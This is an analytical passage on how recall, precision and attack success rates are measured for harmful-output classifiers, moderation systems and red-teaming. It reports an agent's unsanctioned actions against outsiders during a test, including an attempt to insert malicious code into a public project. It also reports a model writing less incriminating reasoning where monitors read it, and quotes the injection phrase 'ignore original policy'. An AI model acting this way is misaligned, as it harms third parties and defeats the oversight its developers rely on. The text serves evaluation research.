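In *SITO*, recall was 93.6% on messages written by Anthropic's Claude, 89.5% on those by Google's Gemini and 67.9% on those by Alibaba's Qwen. The classifier flagged 19 of Qwen's 28 harmful messages, so the 95% interval for Qwen runs from 49% to 82%. Language doesn't explain the gap. All 28 messages were in English, where recall was lower than in the other languages, but recall on the other two models' English messages was still about 89%. Qwen wrote only 54 of the 2,332 messages in the set, as a check on the other two models. If it had written half of the harmful English messages, English recall would have been about 79%.

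It isn't clear which of these figures is closest to recall on messages from real people. The author had planned a set of human-written cases but ran out of time. He was also the only human annotator, and he removed 22 messages as ambiguous, though a platform can't remove such messages from its traffic. The classifier's vendor engaged the company that funded the study, although it had no editorial control.

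An audit of a filter that screens inputs for prompt injection, or hidden instructions meant to hijack a model, found a similar pattern. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, examined the records of their own system on 3,479 malicious and 1,521 benign texts:

| Malicious texts | Number | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 855 | 86.2% |
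| Transformed | 1,708 | 97.0% |
| Labelled synthetic | 830 | 99.9% |
| Other sources | 86 | 86.0% |
| All | 3,479 | 94.8% |

Almost all of the transformed and synthetic texts were copies of original texts inside a fixed wrapper, such as a fake tool response. Only the wrappers for malicious texts contained suspicious phrases, like "ignore original policy". A rule that checked only the wrapper would have found 73% of the malicious texts with no false positives. The paper's separate rule engine, which has 93 patterns, had a recall of only 61%.

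Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could measure the wrapper's effect directly, because the set contained many texts both with and without it. The filter caught 86.2% of malicious texts on their own and 98% of the same texts in a wrapper. For benign texts, the wrapper cut the false-positive rate from 21% to 3%. Adding another 10,000 wrapped malicious texts to the set would raise overall recall from 94.8% to about 97% without any improvement to the filter. Recall on new attacks may be even lower than 86.2%, since the developers had access to all of these texts while building the system.

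The filter's recall also depended on what counted as a flag. The filter could allow a request, block it or refer it to a person. Recall was 94.8% if referrals counted as flags and 0.8% if only blocks did. The filter referred 68% of all requests, malicious or not, which recall alone doesn't show.

Classifiers can also use such shortcuts when a test set combines several public datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts using 18 datasets. Six of these contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a classifier could often get the label right by recognising the dataset. In the usual test, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, one classifier had a 99.6% chance of ranking a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. When Fomin left a whole dataset out of training and tested on that, the figure fell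 to 91.2%. Another classifier, trained to name the dataset a prompt came from, was right 96.6% of the time.

Fomin's test is a better guide to performance on unfamiliar prompts, but each dataset he left out was still a collection of known attacks. Recall could fall further on attacks that nobody has collected.

### Test sets drawn from what earlier filters caught

Using real harmful outputs can make test cases more realistic, but a company usually finds its confirmed harmful outputs with its existing classifier, so they leave out whatever that classifier missed.

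In the running example, the old classifier found 6,000 harmful outputs and the new one found 7,200, with 5,000 in common. Suppose R is 12,000 and the company uses the old classifier's 6,000 finds as its test set:

| Harmful outputs | Number | Recall, old classifier | Recall, new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the old classifier | 6,000 | 100% | 83% |
| Missed by the old classifier | 6,000 | 0% | 37% |
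| All | 12,000 | 50% | 60% |

On this test set, the new classifier appears worse than the old one, and both appear much better than they are. Adding more examples found by the old classifier would narrow the intervals but wouldn't correct the error.

A test set made only of the old classifier's misses has the opposite bias. The old classifier scores 0% on it by design. A replacement that was no better overall, but made its mistakes independently, would score 50%. Developers sometimes choose such cases deliberately, because a set that every system passes can't show progress. The scores then exaggerate the improvement over the system that failed those cases.

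### Recall at a fixed precision

A platform that penalises users automatically may want to know how many violations it can catch while keeping wrongful penalties rare. Its evaluators can set a minimum precision, find the lowest score threshold that meets it on the test set, and report recall at that threshold. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *SIRF* to evaluate a language model that finds accounts breaking the rules of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform. The model's recall was 71.3% with precision of at least 95%.

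The main test set has 1,000 accounts, of which 596 are violating, 250 borderline and 154 benign. The model's recall is 71.3% at a precision of at least 95%, so it found 425 of the violating accounts and wrongly flagged at most 22 of the other 404, a false-positive rate of up to 5.4%. If only 1% of accounts were violating and the error rates stayed the same, precision at this threshold could be as low as 12%. Although recall at a fixed threshold doesn't depend on prevalence, the 71.3% does, because restoring precision to 95% would require a stricter threshold, which would lower recall.

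Wu and colleagues describe the set as following the platform's live distribution. But 60% of all accounts on the platform are unlikely to be violating, so the sample probably comes from accounts that were already under suspicion. In one of its two uses, SIRF checks only accounts that a simpler model has flagged. If the simpler model caught 60% of violating accounts and SIRF caught 71.3% of those, the two together would catch about 43%. The labels treated as correct also come mostly from the platform's past decisions, with people rechecking a random selection. If those decisions missed a violation and nobody rechecked it, a model that caught it would be marked as producing a false positive.

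A few labels can also change the measure sharply. If the threshold allowed 425 correct flags and 22 false ones, precision was 95.1%. With one more false flag it would have been 94.9%, and the evaluators would have had to choose another threshold. They chose the threshold on the same 1,000 accounts they used to measure recall, which they acknowledge is optimistic.

The set's composition also affects comparisons between models. The table compares SIRF with the same base model without the extra training on the platform's rules. The second set has 4,638 accounts, about 200 for each kind of violation or other category.

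| Test set and minimum precision | Baseline recall | SIRF recall |
|---|---|---|
| Main set, 90% | 83.4% | 84.7% |
| Main set, 95% | 56.2% | 71.3% |
| Balanced set, 95% | 78.1% | 79.5% |

SIRF's lead is 15.1 points in the second row and 1.4 in the third. Nearly all the categories are kinds of violation, so more than nine in ten accounts in the balanced set are probably violating. Flagging every account would therefore give precision above 90%, and the models can meet the 95% minimum without a stricter threshold. The 15.1-point lead thus applies to the main set's mix of accounts at one demanding level of precision. Wu and colleagues report that SIRF's original threshold still gave 95.7% precision on the balanced set, but with so few innocent accounts in that set, this is weak evidence that the threshold works elsewhere.

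### Rates in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which report safety tests of new models. Many of the rates in them describe the model's behaviour as a share of test conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the share of responses that did not break its content policies, as judged by another language model. Across categories, this share ranged from 98.8% to 100% on the standard set of harmful requests, and from 80.3% to 98.9% on a harder set based on production data. The model was the same, so the difference comes from the choice of conversations.

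The tables don't give the number of conversations in either set, so readers can't calculate the margins of error. The reported rates also depend on the grading model's recall. On the harder set, the model classified 19.7% of the responses about threatening harassment as unsafe. If it detected only 80% of unsafe responses and had no false positives, the true share would be 24.6%.

The agent asked for the user's confirmation before acting in 91.0% of the test cases where it should have, a figure the card calls recall. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many confirmations as missing. The card states a denominator for only a few results. One is a manual test of eight tasks that might lead the agent to share sensitive data by mistake. The agent passed all eight, but even if these were a random sample of such tasks, the true pass rate could be as low as 69%.

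OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses production-based conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Its fixed set of jailbreak prompts comes from attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those earlier models to score lower. The tests leave out the classifiers that protect the deployed product, so they measure the model alone.

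The Astra card does state a denominator for one comparison. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of times each model actually misbehaved is unknown, so half as many flags means half as much misbehaviour only if the monitor is equally accurate for both models. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. If the monitor raised no false alarms but caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 60% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean that Astra misbehaved only a third less often. To estimate how much misbehaviour the monitor missed, OpenAI would have to label random samples of each model's unflagged tasks.

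## Harmful-output classifiers on live traffic

Live traffic, unlike a test set, doesn't come with labels. A classifier may make millions of decisions a day, and only a few of them are ever checked. Most of those checks are on items the classifier flagged, so the figures companies publish are usually more informative about precision than about recall.

### Which decisions get a label

*Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) explains how Facebook uses its classifiers. Facebook automatically removes a post only if it is confident that the post breaks the rules, because a lower bar would also catch people who describe or condemn hate speech. If it is less certain, it may send the post to human reviewers or show it to fewer people. All other posts stay up. Users can report those posts, and can appeal if Facebook removes their own.

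Each stage produces labels for different cells of the confusion matrix:

| Stage | Items that get a true label | Cells that gain labels |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal | None, unless someone audits or appeals the decision | None at first |
| Review queue | Flagged items that reviewers read | True and false positives |
| Audit of removals | A random sample of removed items | True and false positives |
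| Appeals | Removed items whose authors object | False positives, and true positives when the appeal fails |
| User reports | Items left up that someone objects to | False negatives, and true negatives when the report is wrong |
| Random sample of views | Sampled items left up | False negatives and true negatives |

Without the last row, the only labels for rejected items come from user reports. Users choose what to report, so these labels can't show how common misses are.

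A classifier in a system with several stages can also have several recalls. Suppose the company in the running example automatically blocks the 2,000 highest-scoring outputs and sends the other 8,000 flagged outputs to reviewers. The first group contains 1,460 harmful outputs and the second contains 4,540. If reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful outputs in their queue, they block 4,086 and wrongly clear 454. If the total number of harmful outputs, R, is 12,000, recall is 50% for the classifier, 46% for the whole system and 12% for automatic blocking alone.

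### Precision from audits

Meta's *Precision* describes how the company has people relabel samples of content it has acted on. At the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). About one action in eleven on Facebook was therefore a mistake. These figures do not depend on how many violations Meta missed.

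Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) give a much smaller error figure, stating that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced in a quarter. This figure is close to a false-positive rate because its denominator is all content, most of which is harmless. If a platform had 200 billion items and removed 500 million of them at 91% precision, it would wrongly remove 45 million items, or about 0.02% of the total.

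Counts of appeals can't replace an audit. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* examines a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against adult nudity roughly doubled to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta made more mistakes, but the counts can't show how many, because some people are much more likely to appeal than others. Davy criticised Meta for not publishing its own estimate of precision. Meta began publishing one in 2025.

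### The share found before a user report

Many platforms also publish the share of their removals that they made before any user complained. Meta's *Proactive rate* gives the formula:

proactive rate = items found and acted on before a user report / all items acted on

Rosen reports that this rate rose from 23.6% to over 97% for hate speech on Facebook. In 2025, Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The denominator in these figures leaves out every violation that nobody acted on, so they don't measure recall, though they are easy to mistake for it. Rosen acknowledges this omission, as does Meta in its explanation of the metric.

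The rate can even rise because users report less. In the running example, the classifier finds 6,000 of 12,000 harmful outputs, and the company removes others after user reports:

| Removed after user reports | Proactive rate | Classifier's recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 67% | 50% |
| 1,500 | 80% | 50% |
| 120 | 98% | 50% |

Facebook's own European figures show a similar gap. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the reports that eight platforms filed under the EU's Digital Services Act for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported about 172 million actions taken on its own initiative for breaches of its terms and about 156,000 taken after notices of illegal content. Facebook therefore initiated 99.9% of these actions itself, but it reported a recall of only 52% for its automated systems. The comparison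 is rough because notices of illegal content don't include ordinary reports of rule-breaking.

The proactive rate can also change when detection doesn't. In Meta's example, spammers share 10 million posts containing the same malicious link. If a platform normally finds 4 million of its 5 million removals before users report them, catching all of this spam would raise its rate from 80% to 93%. The rate also depends on counting rules. Under a change recorded in Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, an item that both a user and the classifier found before removal no longer counts as proactive. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a policy of waiting for user reports more often before acting on less severe violations, which would tend to lower the rate even if the classifiers stayed the same.

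The proactive rate does at least set an upper limit on one kind of recall, the share of all violations that the platform finds before a user reports them. The violations that the platform found first and those that users reported first can't together exceed the total. If both groups of removals are equally accurate, a proactive rate of 97% means that this recall is at most 97%.

### Prevalence from random samples of views

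Random samples can reveal violations that neither the classifier nor any user noticed. Facebook (2019) wrote that these missed violations sometimes expose people to more harmful content than slow removal does. To measure them, Meta samples content views, has people label the content, and estimates what percentage of views were of violating content. The estimates for Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 were 0.07% to 0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity, and 0.20% to 0.21% for violent and graphic content.

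Meta calls this figure prevalence, but it measures views that happened despite moderation, not R divided by the number of items. It is closer to a missed-positive rate with each missed item weighted by its number of views, including those before a late removal.

For rare violations, samples often contain too few positives for a precise estimate, so Meta publishes only an upper limit. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, 2020) describes a system that does this daily for hundreds of policy groups. It samples the items that automated removal left up. Violations can be as rare as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 of these items, and on many days the sample contains none.

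Pinterest also measures prevalence daily. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi and Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system that uses machine learning to help choose the views and a language model to label them. One sample provides estimates for different countries, parts of the site and ages of content. The absolute levels for sensitive policies are confidential, so the paper gives its production results only in relative terms.

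Wei and colleagues point out that recall follows directly from prevalence, and speculate that large companies calculate recall internally by comparing prevalence with takedowns. The comparison is simple if the sample consists of items, as in the two-sample estimate described earlier.

Recall is harder to estimate from a sample of views than from a sample of posts. Suppose a platform removes 6,000 harmful posts before anyone sees them and misses another 6,000 among the 990,000 posts it leaves up, so recall is 50%. If every post left up gets 100 views, 0.61% of views are of harmful posts. If the platform shows the missed posts to fewer people, so that they get only 10 views each while harmless posts still get 100, the figure falls to 0.06%, but recall is still 50%. Harm to users may well have fallen by 90%, which is why platforms prefer to count views. Weighting recall by views would require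 knowing how many people would have seen the removed posts, which nobody can observe.

Prevalence can also change because people post different content or reviewers label it differently. Meta attributes a rise of about a third in views of violent content on Facebook, from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, to real-world events. If violent posts became a third more common and recall stayed the same, prevalence would rise by a third. On Instagram, the prevalence of adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed this to changes in its reviewers' training and workflows, which affected how they labelled the samples.

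Researchers outside the platforms can rarely draw such samples. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) notes that there is little direct evidence of how common illegal content is, and estimates a range from the number of comments that disappeared. It treats the result as an upper bound because some of those comments were legal or deleted by their own authors. But the count omits illegal comments that nobody deleted, so it is an upper bound only if there were fewer of those than legal comments that disappeared.

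### Recall figures under the Digital Services Act

European law now requires the largest platforms to publish the recall of their automatic removals. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). In the template, platforms also report the accuracy and precision of these removals and the method used to calculate all three measures.

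Taken together, the three figures also reveal what kind of items a platform tested. Wrong decisions are either missed violations or false flags, so

violating share of items = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The last column below applies this formula to the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected. It assumes that all three figures describe the same items, and rounding makes it approximate.

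| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied violating share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

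TikTok's figures are possible only if nearly every item in the test set was a violation. TikTok removes about 0.5% of uploads worldwide, so the set probably consisted of content already under suspicion. If so, the 93.8% recall doesn't account for violations that nobody suspected. Facebook's lower figure of 52% may be more informative, because it appears to come from a mix much closer to ordinary traffic.

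Snapchat's figures can't all come from one confusion matrix, because precision of 94% and recall of 95% would make accuracy at least 89%. The figures may be averages over countries. YouTube's recall of 0.15% could mean that YouTube counted only a narrow kind of automatic removal. Recall in the running example similarly falls to 12% if only automatic blocks count. Trujillo and colleagues don't explain how each platform counted its total positives, and they advise caution when comparing platforms.

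The meaning of "accuracy" may also change between reports. For the first half of 2025, TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave an accuracy rate of 99.2% without defining it. Six months later, the figure in the new format was 91.8%. A change in definition seems more likely to explain the difference than a sudden drop in quality. Agarwal and colleagues observe that the law doesn't define the term, so a platform could report the share of its decisions that users didn't overturn on appeal. It could then raise that figure by granting fewer appeals.

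### Bounds from reports and appeals

Agarwal and colleagues at Meta propose checking a platform's performance against its own records of corrected mistakes. Their paper is theoretical and reports no data.

The ceiling introduced earlier provides a check on recall. It is T / (T + (1 − d) × C), where T is the number of correct removals, C is the number of items removed only after a confirmed report, and d is the share of those items that were not genuine misses. With T = 6,000, C = 1,500 and d = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.82. A platform that has never audited its removals can still calculate a ceiling by assuming that all of them were correct. If the company had removed all 10,000 flagged outputs without reviewing them, it would still know that recall was at most 10,000 / 11,350, or 0.88.

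The matching result for precision uses successful appeals. Each reversal on the original evidence is an admission that the platform removed something wrongly, so

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − e) × reversals

where e is the share of reversals that were themselves mistaken or made for other reasons. In the paper's example, a platform makes 1,000,000 removals, allows itself an error rate of 3% and reverses 47,000 removals. The budget allows for 30,000 wrongful removals. The platform has therefore missed its target unless more than 17,000 of the reversals, or 36.2%, were not genuine corrections.

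Published reinstatement counts can be large enough to put a useful upper limit on precision. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.36 million, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. If every reinstatement corrected a wrongful removal, precision was at most 95.2%. For the error rate to be 3% or less, at least 37% of the reinstatements must have had other causes. This calculation has to divide by all removals, not only those appealed. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, which doesn't mean that precision was 70%.

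The bound holds even though people who appeal or report are not typical, which would make an estimate unreliable. If only one in ten wrongly removed items led to a successful appeal, the 47,000 reversals would represent 470,000 mistakes, and the platform would have missed its target by even more. The bound also works before all the appeals have arrived, showing that the platform has missed its target once about 64% of the eventual reversals are in.

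Mismatched records are a more serious problem. Suppose the company's classifier correctly removes 6,000 outputs, account bans remove another 4,000 harmful ones, and users report the remaining 1,500 harmful outputs. The recall of the whole system is 10,000 / 11,500, or 87%. Leaving out the bans gives a ceiling of 6,000 / 7,500, or 80%, which is below the system's true recall. The 80% is still a valid ceiling for the classifier alone if it had classified the outputs that the bans removed as harmless, since those are additional misses. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the ceiling describes the classifier or the whole system before counting T.

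An error rate based on reversals must count only reversals of the removals in its denominator. If a platform removed 1,000,000 items in spring and 400,000 in summer, dividing 15,000 reversals of spring removals made in summer by the summer removals would give a false summer error rate of 3.75%. The count must also exclude items restored out of goodwill or because of new evidence. Outsiders would struggle to check any of this. TikTok's report for the second half of 2025 lists 259 million actions taken on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, but the EU's public database of individual decisions contains only 169 million.

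Reversals can be compared with an audit instead of a target, because an audit that estimates precision also gives an upper limit on wrongful removals. More reversals than that limit suggest a fault in the audit or the records, but Agarwal and colleagues show that they don't prove poor moderation. Genuine reversals can't outnumber wrongful removals, so they can exceed the limit only if it is too low. With a valid 97.5% confidence limit, this happens at most 2.5% of the time, whether precision is 99% or 60%.

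Neither bound can show that moderation is good. A platform with no confirmed reports has a recall ceiling of 100%, and it can reach that ceiling by making the report button hard to find. Granting fewer appeals likewise raises the precision ceiling. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed, according to the European Commission. Those cases aren't representative, but they show that a platform's own reversals can omit many mistakes. Such bodies can also add to the count of known misses. Appeals Centre Europe, for example, accepts disputes over potentially violating content that a platform left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

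The check also needs a target that the platform set in advance, independently of its appeals. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish results but not targets, so there may be no target to compare the bounds with.

### Private conversations with chatbots

On a social network, thousands of strangers may see a harmful post, and any of them can report it. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, and someone who asked for help with malware and got it has no reason to report it. Suppose a company correctly blocks 6,000 harmful answers and learns of only 12 that it missed, from police inquiries or published transcripts. It can then conclude only that recall is at most 99.8%. If it missed another 6,000, recall is actually about 50%.

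Wrongly blocked users, by contrast, notice immediately and may complain. The company will therefore hear about many more false positives than false negatives, and can usually bound precision more tightly than recall.

The number of reports also depends on the type of harm. Someone whom a chatbot insults or encourages to self-harm may report it, or a relative may find the conversation later, but someone who wanted the harmful answer won't report it. If the company calculated a single ceiling for all types of harm, reports about insults would lower it without giving any evidence about malware. Agarwal and colleagues say evaluators should run the checks separately for each type.

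A company that keeps its users' conversations can label a random sample of the unflagged ones, which doesn't depend on anyone complaining. Each answer has about one reader, so counting views gives roughly the same recall as counting items. The company still has to choose whether to measure recall by answer or by conversation. Suppose the classifier finds 6,000 harmful answers in 1,500 conversations and misses another 6,000 spread over 3,000 other conversations. Recall is 50% by answer but 33% by conversation.

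Privacy is the main obstacle. Meta's prevalence figures leave out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. A chatbot company could limit its sample to conversations that users agree to share, but people who misuse the chatbot are probably less likely to agree. This selection would make misses look rarer than they are and the estimate of recall too high, whereas it would only make a bound less precise.

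Having a language model label the sample, as Pinterest does, would reduce the number of private conversations that people read. But if that model misses the same harmful answers as the classifier, the sample will appear clean. To check for this, people would have to read a random selection of the conversations that neither model flagged.

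## What red-teaming counts and success rates measure

Few people who get a harmful answer from a chatbot report it, so companies also use people, other models or both to search for inputs that make the chatbot fail. This red-teaming produces a list of failures and often an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test prompts that produce a harmful output. Neither includes the failures the search didn't find.

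### Why a search produces a count without a total

A red team has no list of all possible inputs to sample from. Its search is also adaptive, because red-teamers read each answer before choosing the next input. When something works, they usually try variations of it, so forty successes may come from one weakness.

The number of failures a red team reports depends on what evaluators treat as one failure. Suppose 40 successful attacks all exploit the same weakness, half of them in English and half in Spanish. The team could report 40 failures if it counts attacks, two if it counts each language separately, or one if it counts weaknesses. The number of failures still to be found also depends on this choice, so it has no definite value until evaluators make it.

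Software security has a similar problem. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, separate candidate reports, which only suggest that a defect may exist, from vulnerabilities that a maintainer has confirmed. They object that people in public debate call both "bugs" and treat the counts as equivalent. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of candidate vulnerabilities across major operating systems and browsers. Mozilla reported 271 Mythos-identified bugs for one release of Firefox. The two counts cover different amounts of software, and the findings were checked to different degrees, so comparing the counts does not show which search was more productive.

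### Attempts, prompts and categories

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines attack success rate as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a simple text-matching rule or a language model. A one-shot rate counts every attempt separately. A Top-1 rate allows many attempts at each prompt, takes the best response and counts the prompt once.

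The two rates can be far apart for the same model. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

This holds only if every prompt is equally likely to work. Suppose a red team has 100 harmful prompts, ten in each of ten harm categories, and tries each prompt 100 times. All three patterns below produce about 100 successes in 10,000 attempts.

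| Pattern | Success per attempt | Prompts that ever succeed | Categories with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 1% of the time | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Ten prompts in one category work 10% of the time | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| One prompt works every time | 1% | 1% | 10% |

A reader can't tell from the 1% alone what a persistent attacker would achieve. Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect with 100 prompts from a public test set. As they raised the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, the average one-shot rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the chances of success for individual prompts became much more varied. Repeated attempts help only on prompts that work some of the time, so a Top-1 rate can rise while the one-shot rate stays the same.

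Comparing one attack's Top-1 rate with another's one-shot rate is therefore a mistake, even with large samples. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mismatch to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

When an AI agent works on a long task, evaluators often count runs, meaning complete attempts at the task. In its August 2026 *Incident Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described running a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer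 rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Seventeen of the actions came from nine runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

One run can contain several actions, so dividing 19 by 122 would not give a success rate. AISI also states that the 19 cases were not separate incidents and that most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. The overall 8% depends on which models AISI ran most. At each model's observed rate, 122 runs of Mythos 5 would have included about 26 with an unsanctioned action, and 122 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol would have included three or four.

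If the runs were independent, a gap this large between the two models would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But some runs influenced others, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the intended scope. If Mythos 5 had more of these runs, part of the gap came from the set-up. The zero for the other five models is also weak evidence, because by the rule of three it is compatible with a true rate as high as about 7%.

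AISI was measuring hacking ability when this happened, and nobody was trying to provoke attacks on outsiders. AISI cautions that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts or outside testing.

### How the judge changes the count

Suppose 100 of 10,000 attempts succeed. An automated judge correctly flags 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 1% of the failed attempts. It counts 90 + 99 = 189 successes, so the reported success rate is 1.9% instead of 1%, and more than half of the counted successes are false. Rereading those 189 attempts would remove the 99 false successes but wouldn't recover the 10 real ones that the judge missed.

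Repeated attempts make false positives much more damaging. If a model never gave a harmful answer, the same judge would still record a "success" for 63% of prompts after 100 attempts at each, assuming its errors were independent. Chouldechova and colleagues compare two ways of calculating a Top-1 rate. In one, the judge picks the top response, so a prompt counts as a success if the judge labels any of its responses harmful. In the other, a separate scorer picks one response and the judge assesses only that one, so the judge can make at most one error per prompt.

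### Neither recall nor risk

A red team's recall would be the number of distinct weaknesses it found divided by the number that exist. Attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts, so a team can have a higher success rate than another but lower recall. A team that repeats one reliable attack might succeed in 90% of its attempts but find only one weakness. Another team might find 50 different weaknesses in 10,000 attempts and report a success rate of 0.5%.

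The chance of harm in ordinary use depends on how often people attack the model as well as how often their attacks succeed. Suppose 5% of test attacks succeed. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack of the same kind, about five conversations in a million will produce a harmful answer this way. If one conversation in 100 is such an attack, about 500 in a million will. The red team measured only the success rate, and real attackers may be more or less skilled than the testers.

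Comparing two models requires less information. If both face the same prompts, number of attempts, settings and judge, a difference in success rates is evidence that one of them resists those attacks better. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for this conclusion. First, the quantities behind the rates must be comparable, which depends on the definition of success, the mix of harmful goals and the limits on the attacker. Second, the prompts and the judge must measure those quantities accurately. A shared judge fails the second condition if it misses more of one model's harmful answers than the other's.

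A fixed set of attacks can also be unfair when red-teamers developed it against one of the models, as with the jailbreak prompts in OpenAI's Astra card. Giving red-teamers an equal budget to develop new attacks against each model avoids this, but the result then depends on who the red-teamers are and what they learned from the model they attacked first. Evaluators also need to report refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

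### Discovery rate, coverage and novelty

Some evaluators score the variety of failures as well as their number. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built a system in which a language model writes and revises test prompts. They tried it on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights are public, and looked for six types of failure:

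- reward hacking, or satisfying a metric without doing the task
- deceptive alignment, or signs of concealed goals
- data exfiltration, or disclosing private information
- sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance
- inappropriate tool use
- chain-of-thought manipulation, or plausible but misleading reasoning

Their coverage score is the share of these categories in which at least one response scores above a set threshold. The table gives each method's validated findings for the same query budget and the number of categories in which it found anything.

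| Method | Findings | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5 | 4 of 6 |
| Three human experts | 12 | 5 of 6 |
| Known attack templates | 18 | 6 of 6 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method | 23 | 6 of 6 |
| New system | 47 | 6 of 6 |

The new system found 3.9 times as many failures as the experts. But an expert may spend far longer on each query, so equal numbers of queries don't mean equal effort. The same methods could rank differently by failures found per query, per hour and per dollar.

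Coverage can show when a search keeps finding the same kinds of failure. When Wei, Chen and colleagues removed the rule that pushed their system towards all six categories, it still found 44 failures, but in only two categories. The count alone would hardly have shown this change. However, one finding is enough to cover a category, so the templates reached full coverage with 18 findings, only one of which was chain-of-thought manipulation. Failures outside the six categories, such as dangerous medical advice, would not raise the coverage score however often they occurred.

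Novelty measures how far a finding is from the starting prompts, public benchmarks and known attacks. Twelve of the 47 findings counted as novel. This is some evidence that the system did more than repeat old tests, but the number depends on the list used for comparison and will fall as the list grows.

Raising the prompt limit made little difference. The system found 47 failures with a limit of 1,000 prompts, 49 with a limit of 2,000 and 52 with no limit. The model may have had few other failures, or the system may have been unable to find them. The other methods stopped finding novel failures while the new system was still finding them, so a plateau can easily result from the method's limits.

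The counts also depend on generous definitions. Wei, Chen and colleagues treat realistic but invented personal data as a disclosure risk, even when nothing shows that the model memorised it. They report 89% accuracy for their automatic detector, but that figure doesn't separate false positives from misses. Their tests of the detector's parts also conflict. In one table, removing the semantic analysis lowers accuracy from 89% to 76%, and in another, adding it lowers accuracy from 88% to 76%.

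### Constitutional Classifiers: the automated tests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the most heavily red-teamed safeguards with published results. They screen prompts to Claude models, and the models' answers, for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field.

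Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, report success rates on two sets of attacks:

| Attacks | Claude without classifiers | Claude with classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks on ten chemical-weapons questions | 86% | under 5% |
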